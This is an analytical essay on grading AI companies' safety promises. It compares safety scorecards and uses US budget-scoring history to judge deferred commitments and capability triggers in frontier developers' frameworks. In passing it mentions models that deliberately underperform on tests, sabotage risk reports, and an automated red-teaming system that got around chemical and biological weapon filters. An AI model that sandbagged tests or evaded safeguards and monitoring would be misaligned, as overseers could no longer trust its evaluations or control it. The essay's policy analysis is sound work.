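The Future of Life Institute combines promises, practice and outcomes in a single grade. The fourth edition of its index, from summer 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment looks at the tests that companies ran on their current flagship models, and leaves aside what they say they will do.
- Current Harms covers results on safety benchmarks, protections such as watermarks, major incidents and military use.
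- Safety Frameworks covers the published policies, using SaferAI's list of indicators.
- Existential Safety covers strategies and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing covers what a company publishes, which voluntary codes it has joined and how it lobbies on AI laws.

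The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine returned. They then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each expert graded only the domains in their own field, giving each company one letter per domain. An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

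Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Meta got a D+ (1.32), and Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each got a D-. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that these scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

The index sets no weights within a domain, so an expert can let one indicator determine the grade. This is sensible if some failures matter far more than others, but the institute admits that it makes grades less consistent between experts. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F. SaferAI, by contrast, published the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 marks, so anyone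 who disagrees with a mark can point to the evidence or reasoning they dispute.

The equal weighting of the domains also has odd effects. Three of the four indicators under Governance and Accountability concern whistleblowing. If the experts gave those four indicators equal weight, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of a company's overall grade, compared with a sixth for its entire safety framework.

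A company can also get a grade for Safety Frameworks without having published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published none and each got a D-, with some credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which had published one, got a D.

Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relies mainly on what companies disclose. It says it can't verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company returned the institute's own survey, so a company improves its grade a little just by taking part.

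### Why Meta can beat Google DeepMind

What graders choose to measure can change how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues compare their results with AI Lab Watch, a tracker by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that covers companies' wider safety practices as well as their policies. The two graders gave Google DeepMind the same score but disagreed sharply about Meta.

| Grader | What it graded | Google DeepMind | Meta |
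|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of the framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices in general | 20% | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 76.7% (Google) | 66.7% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | All six domains | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Future of Life Institute, Safety Frameworks only | The framework, as judged by experts | C | C- |

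Meta's framework is more explicit than Google DeepMind's. It describes concrete scenarios the company wants to prevent, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. It also covers monitoring after release in more detail. Google DeepMind's framework uses more discretionary language. For example, its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary". A grader who looks only at the text therefore has reason to prefer Meta's.

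Google DeepMind does better than Meta when a grader counts what the companies have done. In the summer 2026 index, it got a C+ for Risk Assessment and a B- for Information Sharing, while Meta got a D+ for both. Meta also lost credit for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company.

Meta's lead on the text is one point, though, and it depends on the weights. Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment, by 27 percent to 20 percent, and lower on the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted for 40 percent of the total and the others for 20 percent each, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22 percent to 21 percent. The solid finding is that the two companies score nearly the same on the text but differ widely on most other evidence.

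Two graders can disagree even when they set out to grade the same thing. For the index's Safety Frameworks grades, the experts used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, yet they put Google DeepMind slightly ahead. Both companies had revised their frameworks by then, and the experts chose their own weights. The experts had also received the evidence for the other five domains, which may have influenced how they judged the frameworks' text.

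### A changed company or a changed test?

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year, partly to show which companies are improving. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had 35 indicators. The summer 2026 edition kept all of them and added two to Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use.

| | Overall score | Current Harms (7, then 9 indicators) | Risk Assessment (6 in both) | Safety Frameworks (4 in both) |
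|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 → 2.66 | C+ → B- | B → C+ | C+ → B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 → 2.28 | C- → C | B → C+ | C+ → C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 → 2.01 | C → C | C+ → C+ | C+ → C |
| Meta | 1.10 → 1.32 | D+ → D- | D → D+ | D+ → C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 → 0.88 | D → C- | D+ → F | D- → D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 → 0.87 | D+ → C- | D → F | F → D- |
| xAI | 1.17 → 0.65 | F → F | D → D- | D+ → D |
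| DeepSeek | 1.02 → 0.47 | D+ → D- | D → F | F → F |

Meta's grade for Current Harms fell from D+ to D-. One expert cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, the sort of evidence that the new indicator on incidents brings in. Meta may have become more harmful in those seven months, or the index may have started counting harms it used to leave out. We can't tell which from the published grades, because the experts apply their own weights and give one letter for the whole domain. Nobody can remove the two new indicators and work out what Meta would have got on the old seven.

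The same problem affects the companies that improved. According to the institute, documented harms pulled down the grades of companies that had done well on benchmarks. Yet Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades rose even though the new indicators brought criticism of Anthropic over military work and of OpenAI over a lawsuit about a user's suicide. Perhaps their benchmark results improved enough to more than offset the criticism, or perhaps the experts gave those indicators little weight.

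Grades can still be hard to compare between editions when the indicators stay the same. Risk Assessment had the same six indicators in both editions, and Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from B to C+. The companies may have tested their newer models less thoroughly, but the experts may also have come to expect more. The panel had a new member, and the experts now received summaries of AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as a point of reference. The Safety Frameworks indicators also stayed the same, and Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- over the period when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment. One expert said that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others praised the framework's detail and its provision for outside review, which evidently counted for more in the average.

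xAI had the largest fall in points after DeepSeek, and it also failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began. That cost it credit on one indicator directly and left the experts with less evidence on others, even if nothing had changed inside the company.

Letter grades can also make a small change look large. OpenAI lost 0.03 points, which took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The scorecard shows a drop to C, but the report's text still gives OpenAI a C+. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as many points and kept its letter grade. A company would lose more than 0.03 points by dropping one step, say from B to B-, in one of the six domains.

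Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) also lists ways for companies to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". The first suggestion for Anthropic was to publish its full whistleblowing policy, and by summer 2026 the company had published one. This advice resembles the private estimates that CBO gives to committees, and it has the same weakness, because the easiest way to raise a score may do little for safety.

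SaferAI's ratings have also had comparability problems. The first ones, in 2024, were based on every public document, including research papers and model cards. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence to the frameworks because large companies publish more, and because a research paper may describe something a company did once and then abandoned. Those are good reasons, but a company's marks from before and after the change don't measure the same thing.

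Graders of AI developers could borrow a method from CBO, which adjusts its old projections for new laws before judging their accuracy. Whenever the indicators in a domain change, the experts could grade that domain once with the old list and once with the new one, and the institute could publish both results. Detecting a change in the experts' own standards would take more work, because they would have to regrade some of the previous edition's evidence without knowing which edition it came from.

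## How should a scorer treat promises that fall due later?

Many promises in AI safety frameworks are not due yet, so a grader has to decide how much credit to give them in the meantime. Budget scorers face the same problem with bills that spend now and save later. Legislators have found many ways to improve a bill's score by changing only the dates, which is a reason to give developers little credit before they deliver.

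### Moving money across the edge of the budget window

Suppose a government programme pays out $10 billion every 30 September, the last day of the US fiscal year. For a bill that Congress takes up in 2026, the ten-year window runs from October 2026 to September 2036 and takes in ten payments. If the bill moves the last payment to the following day, the score changes like this, in billions of dollars:

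| | Last payment on 30 September 2036 | Last payment on 1 October 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| First nine payments | 90 | 90 |
| Last payment, if inside the window | 10 | 0 |
| Ten-year score | 100 | 90 |
| Total the government pays | 100 | 100 |

The sponsor can now spend $10 billion on something else without raising the bill's score. But the government has gained only one day's interest, about $1.1 million at a rate of 4 percent.

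Congress made a shift like this in its 2001 tax law, which let companies pay one instalment of corporate tax on 1 October instead of in mid-September. That moved about $33 billion into the next fiscal year. In 2010, Congress required CBO, when preparing estimates under the pay-as-you-go law, to ignore any provision that delays payments from the last year of the ten-year window to the year after, or moves revenue from the year after into the last year.

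A sponsor can also stay inside the window and put the savings near its end. In December 2013, Congress allowed an extra $63 billion of discretionary spending for 2014 and 2015. It covered part of the cost by extending automatic cuts to Medicare, the health programme for older people, and to some other programmes into 2022 and 2023. During the pandemic, Congress suspended the Medicare cuts until spring 2022 and added more years of cuts to the end of the schedule.

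### Tax cuts written to expire

Republicans passed the 2017 tax law through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a budget bill by simple majority. Under the Senate's rules, the bill couldn't add to deficits after its ten-year budget window, and Congress had also capped the amount it could add within the window at $1.5 trillion. The drafters kept within both limits by ending most of the tax cuts for individuals after 2025, but they set no end date for the cut in the corporate rate. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the law would cost about $280 billion in 2019 but raise about $33 billion in 2027.

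Few people expected the individual cuts to end, and in July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. The 2025 law also created new deductions, including ones for tips, overtime pay and people aged 65 and over. These expire after 2028, so the law's ten-year score includes only about four years of their cost. CBO later estimated that making several of the law's temporary tax provisions permanent would add roughly $800 billion to deficits over the decade.

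The economist Alan Auerbach analysed these incentives in *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control* (2006). A short window lets a sponsor push costs just past its end. A very long window includes years that today's law has little control over, so the sponsor gets credit for sacrifices that a later Congress would have to make. The best length is somewhere in between, but with a window of any length, a sponsor facing a limit can add an expiry date (a "sunset") to make a lasting policy look temporary.

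A scorer could reduce the effect of the cutoff by counting later years less. If year one counted in full, year two at 90 percent, and so on down to 10 percent in year ten, the one-day shift in the example would improve the score by $1 billion instead of $10 billion. But sponsors would then gain a little from every delay, even well inside the window, and they could still use expiry dates to improve their scores.

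### The cuts that Congress kept overriding

In 1997, Congress adopted a formula called the sustainable growth rate for Medicare's payments to doctors. If spending on doctors' services grew faster than a target tied largely to economic growth, the formula would cut later fees to make up the difference. A cut of about 5 percent took effect in 2002, and doctors protested. Congress blocked or reversed every cut after that.

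Seventeen laws, known in Washington as "doc fixes", overrode the formula. The first was the Consolidated Appropriations Resolution of February 2003 and the last was the Protecting Access to Medicare Act of April 2014. Congress passed six of them between December 2009 and December 2010.

The formula added the savings from skipped cuts to the next scheduled cut, which grew to about 21 percent by spring 2015. CBO had to assume each cut would happen because it was written into law. Its projected deficits were therefore lower than most people expected, and each short-term override looked like a modest new cost. Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, and CBO estimated that the law that repealed it would cost $141 billion over about ten years.

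Congress used a timing shift to help pay for the seventeenth override. An automatic 2 percent cut to Medicare payments was due to run for twelve months from April 2024, but the last six fell after the budget window. The 2014 law changed it to a 4 percent cut for the first six months, which brought the whole saving inside the window.

The formula was precise, specified dates, and took effect without a further vote, so a grader who read only the text would have given it high marks in 2010. By then, Congress had already overridden it about ten times. CBO's rules stopped the agency from using that record, but a scorer of AI commitments can write rules that take such a record into account.

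### What AI developers have left for later

A deferred commitment is a promise whose content or due date the developer will decide later. Anthropic's early policies contained a large one. The company sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It planned to work out the higher levels later, and promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it had developed models at the level below.

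Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated its ASL-3 protections. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeping it would have added "unnecessary complexity", because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 security and deployment standards.

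Developers also change due dates. Anthropic (2026) discloses in its log of policy updates that it finished a 2024 round of model tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. The three-day delay was minor, and outsiders might never have known about it if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it. But under the new interval, a round of tests could finish almost three months after the old deadline without being recorded as late.

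Other developers have also deferred safety work. xAI promised to revise its draft framework within three months but took six. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "research categories", such as models that deliberately underperform on tests, for which the company had not yet set thresholds. Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model in spring 2025, and the first version was short on detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

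### From a pause commitment to a Roadmap

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, from February 2026, no longer includes that commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. The ASL-3 protections remain a unilateral commitment, but security strong enough to keep states from stealing Anthropic's models is only a recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations that depend on its competitors.

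The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its own progress. It may change the goals, though it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious just because it can't meet them.

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that one company can't keep the total risk low. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify what safeguards much more capable models will need, and it now calls lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". Williams and Freund describe a further problem, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic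 a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause or take very burdensome measures.

Their own verdict is mixed. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, partly because a footnote in the old policy let it relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also find the Roadmap's near-term goals easier to assess than the undefined ASL-4 standards. Their main complaint about the Roadmap is that Anthropic sets the goals, judges the results and decides what to redact. They suggest that Anthropic could at least commit to minimum staffing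 or spending for each goal.

Others are much less forgiving. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. He objects that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument that a model is safe, but also decides what counts as a good argument. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the wider retreat from pause commitments "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

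Even so, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's latest voluntary actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". A scorer can credit the pause for as long as it lasts, but there is no promise about the next model to score until Anthropic formalises the pause.

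### How the first Roadmap goals turned out

Anthropic has made the Roadmap unusually easy to follow. It logs each change with a date, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier wording. The accounts of framework changes that Zhu examined were much less complete. Here is how the goals that Anthropic had closed by 19 October 2026 turned out:

| Goal | First due date | Anthropic's account |
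|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Plan an isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Prototype a check on which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
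| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with less adversarial testing than planned |
| Find ways around its safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

This is a fairly good record, but some of the goals were hard to fail. After the data retention report, Anthropic promised that within six weeks it would publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one. In May it announced that it wasn't setting one. One of its current goals, due on 15 January 2027, is to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Keeping a promise like that gives the public some information but doesn't show that anyone is safer, so a scorer should give credit only for publishing the proposal.

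### A scoring rule for deferred commitments

A workable rule could give each commitment a score from 0 to 100:

- A commitment gets 0 while its content is unspecified.
- It gets 25 once the developer names a result that an outsider could check and a date for it.
- It gets 50 when the developer reports that it has delivered, and 100 when someone independent has confirmed this.
- If the first date passes without delivery, the 25 drops to 0, and setting a new date doesn't restore it. The scorer keeps every missed or moved date on a public record.

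The exact numbers matter less than the gaps between them. A promise has to score much lower than delivery, or a developer could do well just by announcing plans. Postponing a promise also has to lower its score. Otherwise, a developer could keep its partial credit forever by moving the date, much as Congress kept the savings from its Medicare formula in the baseline.

The rule applies, for example, to Anthropic's plan for an isolated research environment. The company wanted to learn what its work would look like under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet.

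| Date in 2026 | What happened | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Anthropic listed the environment as one of several candidate projects | 0 |
| 2 April | It promised an inventory of the components needed, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May | 25 |
| 5 May | It moved the date to 30 September | 25 |
| 16 May | The first date had passed | 0 |
| 19 October | It reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" | 50 |

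Anthropic's archive gives 30 September as the completion date, which is on time by the second deadline. The scorer's record would also show the first deadline, 138 days earlier. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the delay, as it moved resources to broader security improvements that it thought would do more good. Under the rule, the developer loses a quarter of the possible points for a few months, whatever its reason, and can still earn all of them by delivering.

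A scorer would want someone independent to see both the inventory and the analysis of costs and timelines before giving the full 100. Anthropic reports that it made the inventory and built prototypes to test the effect on productivity, but that it did not focus on matching physical security. The 100 would cover only the planning exercise, and the secure environment itself would still score 0 because Anthropic had reserved the right to drop the project after that phase.

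A scorer could also use a developer's record to decide how much to trust its next deadline. For example, if a developer had met 12 of its last 20 original deadlines, a new promise might get 15 points instead of 25. Anthropic's seven closed goals are too few for this, because one missed deadline would change the result too much.

Promises should also fall due before the danger they are meant to address. In its current Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says AI might be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its listed goals by then. On 10 November 2026, it told investors that it had already met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing and notes that Anthropic didn't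 think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Two of the listed safety goals, automated investigation of attacks and close monitoring of the company's own AI development, were not due until 1 January 2027. A scorer could treat a goal as due on its calendar date or when the developer declares the threshold met, whichever comes first.

### Could early specification lock in bad mitigations?

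A rule that rewards detail may push developers to choose mitigations before they know what works. The Roadmap contains some evidence for this worry. About a month after Anthropic chose the isolated-environment project, early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one or two years. Anthropic also ran a new check on a sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. If it had been determined to protect a score, it might have continued both for longer than was justified.

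The Medicare formula is a warning here too. Congress wrote the cuts into law years in advance, but when they came due, hardly anyone was willing to make them.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by specifying the result and leaving the method open, as Anthropic did in its goal on testing its safeguards. It promised to get around its own filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty could. It then built an automated system and compared it with the best human submission on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but an outsider with access to the results could check it.

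The scorer can also let a developer replace one mitigation with another and keep its credit, if the developer announces the change before the due date and an outside reviewer agrees that the replacement serves the same purpose at least as well. The training-data check might qualify if a reviewer confirmed that the existing reviews caught the same problems. The reduced adversarial testing would not qualify, because Anthropic reported doing less than it had intended and named no replacement.

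For some future risks, nobody can yet describe even the result a safeguard should achieve. Nobody knows, for example, what evidence would show that a model far more capable than today's isn't hiding its intentions. A developer that admits this would get 0 for the missing safeguard, just as CBO gives no credit for laws that a future Congress might pass. But the developer can still say what it will do in the meantime. OpenAI has not yet worked out the safeguards for its "Critical" level, but it has pledged to halt development at that level. A scorer can give credit now for that pledge while keeping the safeguards at 0, even though OpenAI has left itself some room to adjust its requirements if competitors take more risks.

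## How should a scorer treat a trigger that may never be pulled?

Some promises have no due date and apply only if a condition, or trigger, is met. A developer promises to act if its models become dangerous enough, and Congress promises to cut spending if the deficit grows too large. Whoever made the promise often has a say in whether the trigger counts as met. Congress has been writing budget triggers for four decades and has escaped most of them. Its record suggests that a scorer should give credit for a trigger only to the extent that outsiders could tell it had been met and that someone would then act.

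### Cuts that Congress promised itself

In early 1981, President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, needed a plan to balance the budget by 1984. The cuts he had found fell well short, so he filled the gap with a line for "future savings to be identified", worth about $44 billion in 1984, though nobody had said which programmes would shrink. Howard Baker, the Senate majority leader, called it the "magic asterisk". After a deep recession, large tax cuts and a military build-up, the 1984 deficit came to $185 billion. A line like this is easy to score because it names an amount but no action, and so earns no credit.

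Congress then tried making the cuts automatic. The 1985 deficit-control act, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three Senate sponsors, set a limit on each year's deficit, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit went over the limit, by more than $10 billion in most years, across-the-board cuts would follow, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security and several programmes for poor people were exempt. In billions of dollars, this is how it went:

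| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit as revised in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |

The first cut, of nearly $12 billion, did take effect in March 1986. But the trigger depended on a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, and nothing happened if the deficit later came in higher, so an optimistic forecast was enough to avoid most of the cuts. In October 1989, OMB forecast that the 1990 deficit would be about $16 billion over the limit, and it ended up $121 billion over. Congress also moved a military payday from 1 October 1989 to late September, which put the cost into a fiscal year when a higher deficit could no longer trigger cuts. In 1987 it raised the limits and, after a budget deal with the president, cancelled a $23 billion cut. When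 a far larger cut loomed in 1990, Congress replaced the system with caps on appropriations and a pay-as-you-go rule.

Congress also had trouble deciding who should pull the trigger. It first chose the comptroller general, who heads its audit office. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an officer whom Congress could remove could not hold that power. Congress then gave the job to OMB, which works for the president and so had reasons to prefer an optimistic forecast.

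The current pay-as-you-go law, from 2010, avoids the forecasting problem because its trigger is OMB's running tally of new laws, which anyone can check. If a session ends with a net cost, OMB must order cuts within about three weeks. It has never had to, because Congress has always intervened. Congress exempted the 2017 tax law from the tally. It postponed the cuts due after the 2021 pandemic relief law, then postponed them again a year later.

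The 2025 tax and spending law was a harder test of the trigger. CBO's *Potential Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of a Bill to Provide Reconciliation* (2025) examined a version that would add $2.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. The tally spreads a law's cost evenly over the period, so OMB would have had to cut about $230 billion in a single year. That was more than it could cut under the pay-as-you-go law, which exempts Social Security and caps Medicare cuts at 4 percent. Congress called off the cuts that November in the law that ended a government shutdown.

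This trigger is about as clear as a trigger can be, but Congress can cancel the cuts with an ordinary vote, and both parties have wanted to.

### How CBO scores an uncertain event

CBO often has to score spending that depends on something nobody can predict, such as a crop price. It "considers a range of possible outcomes and their associated probabilities", according to the abstract of its *Estimating the Cost of One-Sided Bets* (2020). It doesn't look only at whether its main forecast would trigger the payment.

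Suppose the government promises to make up the difference whenever the price of a crop falls below $4 a bushel. The harvest is a billion bushels, and the average forecast is $4.50 a bushel.

| Price | Probability | Payment | Payment × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | 25% | $500 million | $125 million |
| $4.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| $5.50 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | $125 million |

The government pays when prices are low and gets nothing back when they are high, so a scorer who looked only at the average price would wrongly report a cost of zero.

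Scorers can estimate the probabilities for crop prices from decades of data. CBO warns that without such a record, the timing and frequency of trigger events can be especially hard to predict. Anyone scoring a promise about AI systems that automate AI research has no such record, because that kind of automation has never happened before.

CBO counts an unlikely payment for less because the government will probably never make it. A scorer of safety frameworks would also have to change this method, because a promise to withhold a dangerous model doesn't lose value when the danger is unlikely, just as a fire door doesn't lose value when fires are rare. The scorer would instead estimate how likely the promise is to work if the danger arrives.

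### Five questions about a trigger

To estimate that probability, a scorer needs to know what the developer measures, what level counts as reaching the trigger, who decides and by when, and what the developer must then do. Stelling and colleagues report that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which makes their answers easy to compare. Anthropic's is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's is the "Critical" level for self-improvement in its April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's is the first "acceleration" level in its September 2025 framework.

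| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Whether models could replace all its research staff, or the pace of AI progress | Whether an AI agent is a superhuman research scientist, or the time a new generation of model takes | The pace of AI progress once a model has helped with AI development |
| At what level? | At up to five times the cost of staff, or double the earlier pace | One-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
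| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| By when? | No deadline for the decision, but a risk report every three to six months | No deadline | No deadline |
| What must follow? | Work on listed safety goals, and risk reports with outside review | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety case before large-scale deployment |

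Anthropic gives the most detail on what it measures. Doubling the pace means making two years of baseline progress in one. If a normal year multiplies computing power by three and the efficiency of algorithms by three, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold, because the two ninefold gains multiply. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

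The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. An outsider would need the company's private data to check most of these conditions.

Under OpenAI's second test, a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, would have to take about four weeks. This is a fivefold speed-up, so a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's. OpenAI's halt applies only at the "Critical" level, and not at the lower "High" level, which a model reaches if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

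The commitment with the stronger consequence has the more distant trigger. OpenAI would have to stop work, but only after a fivefold speed-up. Anthropic's threshold is much nearer, but Anthropic will respond mainly by pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap, as Williams and Freund point out. It was already working on some of those goals. A scorer who graded only the trigger level or only the consequence would get the comparison wrong.

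### How the wording changes

Developers can also make a trigger less likely to bind by rewriting it. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework described AI progress accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The company replaced that benchmark with "historical rates", one of the changes that Stelling and colleagues documented. The old wording gave outsiders a number and a period, so they could at least argue about whether the pace had doubled. Under the new wording, they would first have to agree on which years to compare against and how much acceleration counts as "substantially".

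Stelling and colleagues also found a smaller change at xAI. The company's draft framework of February 2025 described steps it "would" take, but the final version that August described steps it "may" take. Even if the condition for acting is as clear as before, xAI could now do nothing when it is met and still be following its framework.

Either company may have had a good reason. Google DeepMind might have decided that it couldn't measure the 2020–2024 rate reliably enough. But Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment.

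Anthropic does keep such a log, and its later versions have mostly added detail. The company introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. In February 2026 it set the threshold at AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant faster progress.

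The fifth wording, from July 2026, is more contentious. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to identify the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the change ruled out one way of crossing the threshold when the company was already close to it. It took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that Anthropic's next risk report covered.

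### Who wants to declare a threshold crossed?

A developer that declares a threshold crossed must pay for the response its commitment requires. If it stays silent, it pays only if someone can show that it should have declared. Suppose a pause would cost a company $2 billion in delayed sales, and being caught hiding a crossed threshold would cost it $5 billion in fines and lost customers. If outsiders have a 30 percent chance of proving the case, silence has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, which is less than the cost of pausing. If a clearer trigger raises that chance to 60 percent, the expected cost of silence rises to $3 billion, and declaring becomes cheaper.

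This can matter even if nobody lies, because when the evidence is close, people can favour the interpretation that lets them carry on, as OMB could with its forecasts under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings.

In early 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to make a positive case that each new model was far enough below its thresholds. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a good way to handle an uncertain trigger, because the safety work no longer depended on whether Anthropic judged that a model had crossed the threshold.

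The rewritten policy that followed two weeks later dropped the promise to pause and changed how it treats doubtful cases. Doubt about whether the threshold had been met used to count in favour of more safeguards. Anthropic now treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that it is, so a doubtful case stays below the threshold until Anthropic decides otherwise.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, agreed in May that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. For example, METR noted that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one.

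In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

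METR concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July, the date the report covered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

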